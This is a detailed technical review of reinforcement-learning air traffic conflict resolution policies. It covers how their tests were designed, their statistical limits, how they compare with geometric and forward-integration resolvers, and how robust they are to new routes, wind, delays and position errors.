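For airliners under control from the ground, reducing a 64-millisecond search to a few milliseconds would make no practical difference. Autoresolver normally waits until a conflict is eight minutes away to act, new radar positions arrive every 6 to 12 seconds, and a crew may take another 10 seconds to respond. Two airliners flying head-on at 455 knots each close by a quarter of a nautical mile in one second, which a small buffer can cover. They close by 35 nautical miles during a 140-second optimisation, so a search that slow would need a faster fallback.

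A controller trying out different paths on a screen needs quicker responses. Zou and colleagues aimed for 100 milliseconds so that the display would seem to react immediately. Their fastest version, which used no learning, easily met that target.

A small network is more attractive on board an aircraft, where the processor may be much slower. D2MAV-A has about 166,000 weights, which take up less than a megabyte, and each query takes a fixed number of operations for a given number of intruders. The time for a search varies with the traffic. In some of Zou and colleagues' scenarios, changing the order in which the fuller version planned the aircraft changed its running time more than tenfold. Predictable timing could matter more to designers of flight software than a low average running time.

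An on-board system can also combine the two methods. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) replaces the slow search with a policy computed in advance, which produces a complete avoidance path that people or software can quickly check before the aircraft follows it. Its developers demonstrated the system on a full-size Cessna Caravan, but allowed for only one intruder, which did not react. If a policy chooses among only three speed advisories, checking them all takes very little time. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* calls such a check "computationally trivial", though the check looks only one second ahead.

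Very dense traffic strengthens the case for a learned policy, especially for drones, which may have only seconds to react. In such traffic, resolving one conflict more often creates another, and a search that considers many aircraft together soon becomes too slow. Planning for one aircraft at a time avoids most of that computation but may miss the best overall solution.

Fast simulation benefits most clearly. At 200 times real speed, the highest that Pepper and colleagues report, 12 seconds of traffic take 60 milliseconds to simulate. Adding a 64-millisecond search to each 12-second step would more than double the running time. Querying D2MAV-A for 20 aircraft instead would add about 4 milliseconds on a processor that does a billion multiplications a second. A test covering 10,000 hours of traffic would take about 53 hours with D2MAV-A and 103 with the search.

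## How well do learned policies perform, and what do the tests prove?

In simulation, the best learned policies keep almost all aircraft apart on the routes where they trained. They sometimes do better than geometric rules and sometimes worse. Nobody appears to have tested one against a full forward-integration resolver such as Autoresolver. The published tests are far too small to show how often aircraft would collide under a learned policy.

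### The 2019 and 2020 tests

Brittain and Wei tested DD-MARL, their 2019 system, on the two small sectors where it had trained. Thirty aircraft flew through the sector in each episode, entering at intervals of 4, 5 or 6 minutes. The score was the number that left the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft. Over 200 episodes, the average score was 29.99 (standard deviation 0.141) in the sector with two intersections and exactly 30 in the sector where two routes merge.

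An average of 29.99 means that 5,998 of the 6,000 aircraft succeeded. The standard deviation of 0.141 fits a single episode with a score of 28, in which one pair of aircraft lost separation. If the two failures had occurred in different episodes, the standard deviation would be about 0.1.

Brittain and Wei described this as resolving 99.97% of conflicts, but 29.99 out of 30 is a share of all aircraft, most of which would probably never have been in conflict. Two aircraft flying at 450 knots on routes that cross at right angles come within 3 nautical miles of each other only if they reach the crossing less than 34 seconds apart. With an aircraft every five minutes on each route, that would happen to about 23% of aircraft at each crossing if they all held their speed. On that rough estimate, the 200 episodes contained about 900 conflicts, and the network resolved 99.9% of them.

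The encounters may also have been less varied than the number of episodes suggests. Aircraft started from the same positions in every run. If the intervals were always exactly 4, 5 or 6 minutes, two aircraft holding the same speed would reach a crossing a whole number of minutes apart, plus a constant that depends on the routes. Only one or two of those gaps are short enough to cause a conflict, so each crossing would have produced only one or two basic conflicts. Earlier speed changes would have added some variety.

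In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Wei and Xuxi Yang tested D2MAV-A on three layouts with different numbers and arrangements of crossing routes. Aircraft entered at intervals of 3 to 6 minutes, which could vary in 12-second steps. The comparison included two older designs, D2MAV, which reads the other aircraft one at a time with an LSTM network, and D2MA, which takes in only the nearest five. Each also had a second version that ranked aircraft by their timing at the intersection instead of by distance. The comparison also included a random policy that chose among the three speed advisories with equal probability. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over 200 episodes.

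| Policy | Layout A | Layout B | Layout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2MAV-A | 29.99 ± 0.141 | 30 ± 0 | 30 ± 0 |
| D2MAV, by distance | 29.95 ± 0.312 | 29.61 ± 0.865 | 29.57 ± 0.997 |
| D2MAV, by time | 29.97 ± 0.243 | 29.32 ± 1.21 | 29.36 ± 1.18 |
| D2MA, by distance | 29.88 ± 0.475 | 29.93 ± 0.368 | 28.76 ± 1.56 |
| D2MA, by time | 29.84 ± 0.578 | 29.94 ± 0.395 | 28.52 ± 1.70 |
| Random | 17.77 ± 2.86 | 10.36 ± 3.10 | 17.45 ± 2.80 |

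D2MAV-A again failed to separate one pair of aircraft, on layout A. The older designs did almost as well there but worse on layout C, where D2MA failed to separate about 4% of aircraft. D2MA's median score on layout C was still a perfect 30, so a perfect median is weak evidence of safety.

Attention may not explain all of the improvement. D2MAV-A used 30 episodes for each weight update, whereas earlier work used five. All the designs trained for 100,000 episodes, but on layout C only D2MAV-A reached a perfect average over 150 consecutive training episodes. The others might have caught up with more training.

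The random policy is a weak baseline because random speed changes cause conflicts of their own. It failed to separate 41% of aircraft on layout A and 65% on layout B. At a single right-angled crossing with this traffic, only about 25% would lose separation if every aircraft held 450 knots. Testing a policy that always chose "hold" would have shown how much of the score came from the network rather than the spacing of the traffic.

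Brittain, Yang and Wei also ran the trained D2MAV-A network with 10 to 100 aircraft per episode. The intervals between aircraft did not change, so episodes with more aircraft lasted longer but the sector was no busier. The success rate stayed constant, and they concluded that the method does not depend on the number of aircraft. The result is evidence that performance does not deteriorate over a long run, but it provides little evidence about performance in denser traffic.

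Several simplifications made both tests easier than real control. All the aircraft were of one type, a Boeing 747-400 in 2019 and an Airbus A320 in 2020. The simulator also allowed a much wider range of speeds than a crew would have at cruising altitude. The 3-mile minimum left fewer conflicts to resolve than the usual 5 miles, which would raise the share of aircraft in conflict at a right-angled crossing from 25% to about 42%. But a policy that can only change speed has a harder task than a controller, who can turn an aircraft or have it climb.

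### Comparisons with geometric rules

Researchers at Delft have made the most direct comparisons of learned policies with modified voltage potential (MVP), a geometric rule that finds the smallest velocity change needed to clear an intruder. MVP is a hard benchmark to beat, and *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) describes it as outperforming more complex methods.

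Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with a learned policy for small drones, which had to stay 50 metres apart horizontally or 15 feet vertically. Every second, the policy could turn a drone by up to 15 degrees and change its speed by up to 5 metres a second. A second version could also make the drone climb or descend. The input included the predicted distance and time of closest approach for each of the four nearest drones. Unlike Brittain and Wei's network, this policy received the results of a straight-line forward check and only had to learn how to respond to them.

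The policy trained on 16 traffic scenarios, each with about 576 drones over 144 square nautical miles. By the end of training, it resolved 99.7% of conflicts using turns and speed changes, and 99.83% when it could also change altitude. MVP had fewer losses of separation in the first case and about the same number in the second.

Ribeiro and colleagues then ran the learned policy and MVP on new 30-minute scenarios. At half the training density, with only turns and speed changes allowed, the learned policy had fewer losses of separation than MVP. At the training density the two were similar, and at one and a half times that density the learned policy was worse. Overall, they judged the learned policy less effective than MVP at reducing losses of separation.

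The learned policy was more cautious than MVP, which reacts only to predicted conflicts. It kept away from nearby drones that were not yet in conflict and turned early when another was approaching head-on. This worked well where there was space, but in dense traffic the policy had to avoid too many drones at once.

When the policy could change altitude, it spread the drones over three layers, which led to fewer conflicts than with MVP. That advantage depends heavily on the set-up, because all the drones began at the same altitude with empty airspace above and below. Airliners already occupy many levels, so a climb is more likely to cause a conflict.

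*Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links a policy's preventive behaviour to fewer knock-on conflicts than analytical methods produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compares learned drone policies with MVP when the position data contain errors. The learned policies consistently had fewer losses of separation, and resolved conflicts mostly by changing speed. So in good conditions, a learned policy can match or beat a strong geometric rule. But MVP, unlike Autoresolver, does not check its manoeuvres for new conflicts, so a policy that beats MVP would not necessarily beat Autoresolver.

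### Real schedules and a one-step search

Ghosh, Laguna and colleagues used more realistic traffic in *A Deep Ensemble Method for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2021 at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. They took a day's schedule of 1,668 flights in southern Europe and shifted departure times by up to half an hour to create 1,000 training scenarios and 30 test scenarios.

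The system combines two policies that change only speed. One is a neural network, and the other chooses an action by comparing the current situation with stored examples. A second neural network learns which of the two policies to follow. The reward included penalties for conflicts, congestion, delay and extra fuel.

The ensemble's two baselines were Brittain and Wei's 2019 method, adapted to the new reward, and a simple local search. In the local search, each aircraft picks the speed that gives the best result at the next step if the others hold theirs, which is a crude form of forward checking. The table shows how much each method improved the total reward compared with flying the scheduled speeds.

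| Method | High fuel cost | Medium fuel cost | Low fuel cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | About 0% | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| Local search | 5.5% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Ensemble | 3.6% | 12.1% | 18.8% |

The local search did better than the 2019 method in two of the three settings and almost as well in the third. It also beat the ensemble when fuel was expensive. So a learned policy does not always beat even a crude search, although the ensemble did clearly better in the medium setting, which Ghosh and colleagues considered the most realistic.

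These percentages measure the combined reward, so a method could improve its score by saving fuel without preventing any conflicts. Ghosh and colleagues also tried a reward that covered only conflicts, as Brittain and Wei's did, and the ensemble outperformed the 2019 method by 17%. The ensemble still did not eliminate conflicts. Each conflict cost 1,000 points, and their charts of the conflict penalty span roughly 20 to 60 points per aircraft, which suggests about two to six penalties per hundred flights, depending on the method and the fuel cost.

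### MIT Lincoln Laboratory's distributed version

In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, Brittain and two colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated air taxis over New York. The aircraft flew between 29 landing sites along helicopter routes, in five lanes from 400 to 1,600 feet. A new policy, SACD-A, could change an aircraft's speed or lane, and the researchers gave D2MAV-A the same choices for comparison. They tested both on 100 randomly chosen three-hour periods.

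Their main measure was the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the policy divided by the probability without it. They counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 1 means the policy brings no benefit, and 0 means it prevents every such event. The ratio compares the policy with uncontrolled traffic, which the 2020 tests did not do.

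SACD-A had a lower risk ratio than D2MAV-A at every fleet size. In a fleet of 100 with at least 95% of aircraft using the policy, its ratio was 0.05, so about one in 20 near mid-air collisions still occurred. SACD-A's training setup processed 2.36 billion steps of experience in the time allotted, while D2MAV-A's processed 256 million, so the result does not show that SACD-A learns more from the same data.

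### Tests with airliners

Badea, Groot and colleagues, in *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a policy under conditions closer to those of airliners. The simulated aircraft flew at 400 to 500 knots, with a minimum separation of 5 miles, along routes that changed between episodes. Every five seconds, the policy could turn each aircraft by up to 22.5 degrees or change its speed.

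With ten aircraft, the policy averaged 0.52 losses of separation per episode, or about one for every 19 aircraft. With 20 aircraft, twice the number in training, the average rose to 7.22. In most losses the aircraft still passed 4 to 5 nautical miles apart. D2MAV-A had one loss for every 6,000 aircraft on layout A. The two policies' rates are not directly comparable because their tasks differed, and scores depend heavily on the routes, the separation minimum and the freedom to manoeuvre.

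Badea and colleagues assumed that aircraft turned and changed speed instantly, which should have made separation easier. They did not compare their results with those of a geometric method. Their paper gives the airspace's area as 125 to 250 square nautical miles, but this must be a mistake. An average episode lasted more than 20 minutes, long enough to fly about 155 nautical miles at 450 knots, and a square airspace of 250 square nautical miles is less than 16 nautical miles across.

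Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also simulated en-route traffic in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, with one learning aircraft among about 36 others that kept to their routes and never reacted. Every 30 seconds, the learning aircraft chose one of 27 combinations of heading, speed and level. Its policy starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a choice of manoeuvre, which is meant to preserve several good options instead of settling on one.

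In the densest traffic Li and colleagues tested, the aircraft reached its destination without coming within 0.2 kilometres of another in 94.1% of episodes. These episodes counted as successes even if the aircraft broke the 10-kilometre separation minimum on the way, so the 94.1% does not measure how often it maintained separation. Near mid-air collisions were about 59% less frequent than with the next-best learned method.

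More recent studies also compare learned methods with each other. Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek (2025), in *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution*, compared five training algorithms on civil traffic. Training first in a simple simulator and then in a detailed one raised the reward by up to 37% compared with training only in the detailed one. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) reports a near-zero rate of near mid-air collisions and better results than a network using attention alone, but the method is intended for air taxis and similar traffic.

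None of these studies includes Autoresolver or a comparable resolver, even though Brittain and Wei cited Autoresolver as an inspiration in 2019. Autoresolver's results, such as resolving every non-arrival conflict in Erzberger's Cleveland simulations, came from different traffic, with a different separation minimum and a full range of manoeuvres. A fair comparison would give both systems the same flights, position errors and permitted manoeuvres, then count losses of separation and delay. Until someone does this, there is no good evidence that a learned policy separates airliners better or worse than a forward-integration resolver.

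### Events between the checks

Brittain and Wei appear to have scored their tests only at the 12-second steps, which could miss brief losses of separation. Two aircraft at 460 knots on perpendicular routes move 2.17 nautical miles relative to each other between checks. If two successive checks fall at equal distances before and after the closest approach, both could show 3 nautical miles when the aircraft had passed only 2.8 apart:

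√(3² − (2.17/2)²) ≈ 2.8

For a head-on pass, the hidden distance could be as little as 2.6. These breaches are small, but the score would count them as successes, and closer checks later could not recover them from the published averages.

A simulator that checks distances at longer intervals can miss far more near mid-air collisions. Li and colleagues moved their aircraft in steps of about 30 seconds. Two aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour on perpendicular tracks are within 0.2 kilometres of each other for at most 1.3 seconds. If the simulator tested distances only at each step, it would catch no more than about one in 24 of these near mid-air collisions. The comparison between policies might still be fair, since the simulator would undercount collisions for all of them, but the absolute rate would be much too low.

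Ghosh and colleagues used four-minute time steps and calculated the reward from the distances between aircraft at each step. Two aircraft crossing at right angles, each flying at 450 knots, are within the study's 10-kilometre limit for at most about a minute, so at least three-quarters of such conflicts would fall between steps and go uncounted. Simulators can avoid this error with little extra computation by using the closest-approach formula between steps.

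### What 200 episodes can show

Even with perfect measurement, a small test leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. Suppose that each episode has the same probability p of at least one loss of separation, independently of the others. The probability of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

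For the 200 episodes without a failure at the 2019 merge, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5%. If one aircraft enters each of the two routes every five minutes, an episode lasts about 75 minutes, so a policy that failed in 1.5% of episodes would lose separation about once every three and a half days of continuous traffic. At the intersections, where one episode in 200 failed, the upper limit is about 2.35%.

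Some recent tests are even smaller. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) evaluates each method on 25 random episodes in each of two scenarios. Even if a method succeeded in all 25 episodes of a scenario, its true failure rate could still be 11%.

These limits apply only to the traffic that the test sampled and to the one network that was tested. The failure rate could be much higher on a different route layout, and training again from another random starting point would produce a network with different weights. To judge the method, researchers would have to train several networks and report how much the results varied.

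### From losses of separation to collisions

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, uses a much stricter measure when it assesses separation standards. Its target level of safety for en-route airspace is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from collisions, for each dimension of separation: vertical, lateral and along the track. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below this target, a test would need about 600 million flight hours without a collision:

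3 / (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million

If each aircraft spent 15 minutes in Brittain and Wei's sector, 200 episodes contained only 1,500 flight hours. That is far short of 600 million hours, which would take more than 600 years to collect from real traffic at Maastricht's 2025 volume, assuming each flight spent half an hour in its airspace.

To compare the 2019 score with the ICAO target, we have to multiply the rate of losses of separation by the probability that a loss becomes a collision. As a rough illustration, suppose that pairs of aircraft that lose separation at the same level are equally likely to pass at any distance from 0 to 3 nautical miles. About 1.2% would then pass within 211 feet, the wingspan of a 747-400. If we count those as collisions, one loss in 1,500 flight hours would mean about one collision in 130,000 flight hours, roughly 1,500 times the target rate.

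The true figure could be much lower or higher. TCAS and an alert crew would prevent many of these collisions. A policy that mostly breaks the minimum by a small margin, with aircraft passing 4.8 miles apart instead of 5, would also cause far fewer collisions than the estimate suggests. Badea and colleagues' results give some support for this. But if a policy occasionally ignores an aircraft altogether, a dangerous proportion of its losses of separation could become collisions, even if those losses are rare. Researchers therefore need to measure how close the aircraft come, as well as how often they break the minimum.

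### How rare-event simulation narrows the gap

More simulations would help. At 200 times real speed, with 20 aircraft in the sector, one simulator would need about 17 years to simulate 600 million flight hours. A thousand copies running in parallel could do it in about six days. Rare-event methods can greatly reduce this time by focusing on the runs most likely to end in a collision.

One method, called splitting, breaks the path to a collision into stages. Researchers might first estimate how often two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles, then start many new runs from those situations to see how often they come within 2, and so on down to a collision. Multiplying the probabilities gives the overall rate. With four stages that each have a probability of 1 in 100:

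0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸

Estimating this probability to within about 10% by ordinary simulation would take about 10 billion runs. If the stages are independent, about 40,000 runs at each of the four stages, or 160,000 in total, would give similar precision. The new runs must vary, for example in wind or pilot response, because a fixed policy in a fixed simulator would repeat the same outcome.

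Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then corrects for this in the result. Suppose a crew responds more than a minute late to one instruction in 10,000. Researchers could make half of the simulated responses late and count each resulting collision as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a collision. They would see many more failures without overstating the real rate.

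*Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* recommends large random simulations and adaptive stress testing, in which a second program searches for conditions that make the policy fail. This search can expose a weakness quickly, but it does not by itself give the failure rate, because it looks for bad cases. Splitting and importance sampling are better for estimating that rate.

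All these methods still depend on the simulator. If a transponder fault made an aircraft invisible to the policy once in 10 million flight hours, and a tenth of these faults led to a fatal accident, the fault alone would cause 10 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, twice the ICAO target for one dimension. If the simulator omits the fault, no number of runs will reveal it. Testers need data from real operations to decide which faults, delays and weather to simulate, and how often each should occur.

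### The claim of a "safety guarantee"

Brittain and Wei wrote in their 2019 abstract that their system achieves "extremely high traffic throughput with safety guarantee". Their tests do not support the claim of a safety guarantee, which would have to cover every situation within stated limits, including those that never came up in the 200 episodes. Even in that small sample, one pair lost separation. The perfect score at the merge is better evidence, but it does not rule out failures there. Formal methods can sometimes prove a narrower property of a network, but Brittain and Wei did not attempt this.

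They speculated that some arrangements of aircraft might make 3 nautical miles of separation impossible, and proposed alerting a human controller in those cases. The network they tested could output only three speed advisories, so it could not issue such an alert. Their 2020 abstract with Yang refers instead to "high traffic throughput under uncertainty" and does not mention a guarantee.

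## What happens when traffic, routes or position data differ from training?

A learned policy can lose separation far more often on a new route layout or in denser traffic than under the conditions it trained on. Its weights stay fixed, so it applies what worked in training even when the situation differs. A forward-integration checker takes the new routes as input and recomputes the paths, but it fails when its model of how aircraft fly is wrong.

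The crossing pair from earlier sections shows the difference. Aircraft A is 40 nautical miles from the crossing and B is 43, both at 450 knots. If two aircraft fly at the same speed and one is g nautical miles further from the crossing, they pass at a distance of

d = g cos(θ/2)

where θ is the angle between their headings. At a right-angled crossing, B must be about 7 nautical miles further away than A for them to pass 5 apart. Suppose planners redraw B's route so that the headings differ by 150 degrees, which is closer to head-on. B must now be about 19 nautical miles further away, and a policy fitted to the right-angled crossing would slow it far too little.

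The 2019 network's input partly reflects the new route, because the distance between the two aircraft rises from 58.7 to 80 nautical miles. But training on a single layout would not have taught the network what that increase indicates. A forward-integration checker only has to be given the new route to account for the change.

### Moving a policy to a new layout

In 2021, Guo and colleagues trained a version of D2MAV-A on one simple layout, then tested it on three others without further training. Each score is the number of aircraft, out of 30, that left the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another, averaged over 50 simulations. The figure after each arrow is the score with an add-on module.

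| New layout | Light traffic (6–10 minutes apart) | Training density (3–6 minutes) | Dense traffic (2.6–3 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 27.40 → 27.83 | 24.60 → 27.60 | 22.60 → 26.40 |
| C | 28.00 → 30.00 | 25.69 → 29.81 | 18.80 → 29.20 |
| D | 26.17 → 26.80 | 23.48 → 25.05 | 20.87 → 24.40 |

Layout B comes from the 2020 tests, where D2MAV-A scored the maximum of 30 after training on it. At the same traffic density, the policy that had not trained on layout B failed to separate about 18% of aircraft there. Even in light traffic it failed to separate 7 to 13% of aircraft, so density alone does not explain the failures.

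The module is meant to make the policy less sensitive to details of its training. It makes five copies of the input and randomly alters each value by up to a tenth of its range. It also switches off each of the network's nodes with a probability of 0.2, and runs every copy through the network five times. Each copy then produces one action, and the module selects the most common one. Unlike a runtime check, it does not test whether the selected action is safe.

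It improved every score, but on layout D it still left about one aircraft in six without safe separation at the training density. Altering the inputs and switching off nodes worked about as well separately as together, and on layouts C and D either method alone did better than the combination.

### Retraining on a mix of layouts

More training is the obvious remedy. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* tested this by choosing one of its three layouts at random for each episode. A network that started from weights trained on layout C reached a perfect average over 150 consecutive episodes after 908 episodes. A network that started from random weights took 37,172 episodes, about 41 times as many.

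This comparison overstates the benefit of starting from a trained network. The network had already needed 68,912 episodes to reach the same standard on layout C, which made up about a third of the mixture. Including those episodes brings the total to 69,820, more than training on the mixture from scratch. An operator that already has a trained policy would still save training episodes. But the network was training on the layouts it adapted to, so the result is no evidence that it could handle a new layout without further training.

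Training on the mixture from scratch also took fewer episodes than training on layout C alone. Brittain, Yang and Wei suggest that the easier layouts prepared the network for the harder one, and that variety kept it from fitting one layout too closely. If variety does help, it makes sense to vary the layout throughout training.

### Training on random crossing angles

In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (January 2026), Arsyi Aziz and Peng Wei used a circular training sector with a radius of about 30 nautical miles, crossed by two routes. The angle between the routes varied at random from 0 to 180 degrees, and each episode had between 1 and 20 aircraft. The aircraft were air taxis and similar vehicles with preferred speeds of 60 to 120 knots. Every second, each could speed up or slow down by 5 knots or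 hold its speed, and it could slow to a hover.

They also removed the route labels. For each intruder, the network receives its distance, its bearing relative to the ownship's heading, and its relative speed along and across the line between them. Rotating the whole layout leaves these numbers unchanged, so the network does not have to learn the same crossing again for every compass direction. The drawback is that the inputs omit the next turn on either aircraft's route.

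Aziz and Wei tested the policy on three new layouts. The first had three routes merging at a point, the second added a four-way crossing after the merge, and the third had random routes across the sector, each with one turning point. For each of three separately trained sets of weights, they ran 1,000 episodes on each new layout and on the training layout. The baseline was an older design that uses attention alone. They counted an approach within 500 feet as a near mid-air collision and used a separation minimum of 5 nautical miles. Time in loss of separation is the total in seconds across all pairs of aircraft.

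| Layout | Near mid-air collisions per episode: attention only | One-layer transformer | Seconds in loss of separation per episode: attention only | One-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training layout | 0.081 | 0.005 | 2,191 | 1,016 |
| Merge | 0.005 | 0.001 | 225 | 30 |
| Merge and crossing | 0.010 | 0.000 | 556 | 97 |
| Random routes | 0.012 | 0.003 | 1,486 | 1,569 |
| Average of all four | 0.027 | 0.002 | 1,115 | 678 |

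The overall figures of 0.002 and 0.027 include the training layout, where the older network did worst. On the three new layouts alone, the averages are about 0.001 for the transformer and 0.009 for the older network. The standard deviations suggest that the count includes both aircraft in each encounter. If so, the transformer had about 6 encounters in 9,000 runs on the new layouts, which is still a large improvement on the older network's 40.

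The cause is harder to identify. A three-layer transformer averaged 0.037 near mid-air collisions, more than the older network, so using a transformer does not necessarily help. Aziz and Wei think the deeper network may have had too little training or put too much weight on flying at the preferred speed. The low figures for the two merging layouts also do not rule out a loss of performance from transfer. Every aircraft in those layouts preferred 110 knots, whereas preferred speeds varied in training and some training routes met almost head-on, which speed changes can do little about.

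Randomly drawn routes were the hardest test of transfer, and on them aircraft controlled by the transformer spent slightly longer in loss of separation than those controlled by the older network. For this test, Aziz and Wei let the simulator end an aircraft's flight early if it had lost separation and could brake to a stop, because some random layouts would otherwise have forced every aircraft to hover. This rule probably made both networks' results on these routes look better than they were.

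### How a policy avoids collisions but breaks the minimum

An average of 678 seconds is more than 11 minutes of lost separation per episode, and 1,569 seconds is about 26 minutes. This can happen with almost no near mid-air collisions, because aircraft can breach the 5-mile minimum and still be miles apart. Two aircraft flying at 110 knots that cross at right angles and pass 3 nautical miles apart spend about three minutes inside the minimum. If one follows the other 4 nautical miles behind for 20 nautical miles, that pair alone adds 655 seconds.

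The reward encourages this outcome. The policy loses 100 points for a near mid-air collision, and its penalty for a loss of separation grows as the aircraft get closer. When it cannot avoid both, it scores better by accepting a long loss of separation at a greater distance. An aircraft can easily do this by hovering 2 nautical miles from the traffic. Some losses of separation may also have been unavoidable, because aircraft could enter as little as 60 seconds apart. At 110 knots, two aircraft entering the same route 60 seconds apart would start 1.8 nautical miles from each other.

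An airliner cannot stop, and it covers 5 nautical miles in 40 seconds at 450 knots, compared with two and a half minutes at 120 knots. The near-zero collision rate is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would perform with airliners. Time in loss of separation is more relevant to en-route control, and by that measure the policy would be unacceptable.

### When the flight model is wrong

Forward integration is not trained on any airspace layout, but its predictions can still be wrong. In Erzberger's Cleveland tests, the same engine simulated the aircraft and predicted their trajectories. In *Relative Significance of Trajectory Prediction Errors on an Automated Separation Assurance Algorithm*, Lauderdale, Cone and Bowe (2011) instead used two copies of the equations of motion. They flew the simulated aircraft with one and used the other, after introducing an error, to generate predictions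 for Autoresolver.

The test covered three busy hours of American traffic, with more than 9,000 flights. Without conflict resolution, aircraft lost separation over 1,800 times. Autoresolver with perfect predictions left about 25 losses, all because aircraft had entered the simulation too close together. That number roughly doubled when predicted winds were 25% too strong, and errors of up to 5% in cruising speed had a similar effect.

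Errors in predicting descents caused more losses of separation. Losses rose to about 120 when the predicted start of descent was wrong by up to 10 nautical miles, and to over 110 when the predicted descent speed was wrong by up to 10%. These errors put an aircraft at a different altitude from the one predicted, but the buffers in the test added only horizontal distance. Lauderdale and colleagues therefore recommend a vertical buffer as well.

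Autoresolver still prevented more than 90% of the losses of separation with any one of these errors. The study did not test several errors at once, as would occur on real flights. Even errors that caused few losses added delay. The 25% wind error more than doubled the total delay, from about 750 minutes to over 1,600, because Autoresolver moved aircraft that did not need it and sometimes had to move them again.

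A checker can allow for such errors explicitly. In *Robust aircraft conflict resolution under trajectory prediction uncertainty*, Dias and Rey (2020) look for manoeuvres that keep aircraft apart for every velocity error within a stated range. This works only if the real error stays within that range, but an engineer can check the range against recorded flights. A trained network has no stated range that could be checked this way.

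### Wind and delayed responses

Wind can make a learned policy wrong about which aircraft will reach a crossing first. In still air, aircraft A gets there after 320 seconds and aircraft B after 344, so it makes sense to slow B. If a 60-knot wind blows from the east, directly against A, A's speed over the ground falls to 390 knots, while B, with the wind across its path, still makes 446. B now reaches the crossing first, and they pass 1.8 nautical miles apart. If the policy judged by airspeed and slowed B by 24 knots, as it might in still air, they would pass only about 0.2 nautical miles apart.

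The policy chooses again every 12 seconds, so it could change its advice if A's distance to the crossing was shrinking too slowly. How well it did so would depend on whether it had been trained with wind. Aircraft normally broadcast their ground speed, and using that as the input would avoid most of the problem. A forward checker with a good wind forecast would predict the right order from the start and could allow for a change of wind further along the route.

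Delayed responses cause a different kind of error. Lauderdale and colleagues assumed that a crew would typically begin a speed change 40 seconds after the instruction (range 20 to 60 seconds). In 40 seconds, the network selects an advisory three more times. If it keeps advising B to slow down until B reaches the right speed, B could continue slowing for 40 seconds after the advice changes to "hold". At one knot a second, B would end up 40 knots too slow. Including earlier advisories in the input would help the network account for instructions the crew had not yet carried out.

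Forward integration also performs worse with delays. In the 2011 test, losses of separation rose from about 25 to about 50 with the widest spread of starting times.

Badea and colleagues tested their airliner policy with wind, position errors and delayed manoeuvres, and concluded that it could still keep aircraft safely apart. "Safely" overstates the result, because their ten-aircraft tests had about one loss of separation for every 19 aircraft. The study is better evidence that a policy can withstand these disturbances than that this policy was safe without them.

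### Errors in position data

D2MAV-A and most similar systems assume that every aircraft broadcasts its position accurately. Those positions usually come from satellite navigation, which buildings can degrade and attackers can falsify (spoofing). One bad source can corrupt the positions of the ownship and its neighbours at the same time.

Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, trained a policy to tolerate such errors. They simulated delivery drones on two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross and later merge. They first trained an ordinary policy on accurate data, then a second one on simulated flights in which some observations were wrong, by up to 60 metres in position and by smaller amounts in speed and heading. Within those limits, the training program selected the errors that produced the worst rating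 of the situation from the first policy's critic.

The training objective had two further terms. One penalised the policy for changing its action probabilities when only the data had changed, and the other kept it close to the original policy when the data were accurate. Without the second term, the drones had many near mid-air collisions even with perfect data.

Across 100 episodes at each error rate, the ordinary policy kept near mid-air collisions close to zero until about 25% of observations were wrong, and the policy trained for robustness did so until about 35%. When 95% were wrong, the ordinary policy had about 18 near mid-air collisions per episode and the robust one about 5. With accurate data, the robust policy performed as well as the ordinary one.

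In these tests, errors occurred independently in each observation, so accurate data soon followed most of them. Real faults and deliberate interference tend to last longer. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as errors become more persistent, and they did not test late or lost messages. They also compared the robust policy only with the ordinary one, so simpler training with random errors might have worked as well.

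A 60-metre error matters less for airliners. It is more than half of the 100-metre threshold for a near mid-air collision in the drone study, but only 0.6% of 5 nautical miles. Controllers can also compare broadcast positions with radar. A large, lasting error would still be dangerous with either method, since a forward checker that starts from the wrong position predicts the wrong path.

### Aircraft that do not cooperate

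Every aircraft in the 2019 and 2020 tests followed the same policy. In service, a crew might decline an advisory because of turbulence, or an aircraft might not carry the system. Suppose the policy has learned to resolve the crossing conflict by speeding A up by 23 knots and slowing B by the same amount. The aircraft pass 5.1 nautical miles apart if both follow the advice at once, but 3.7 nautical miles apart if A ignores it.

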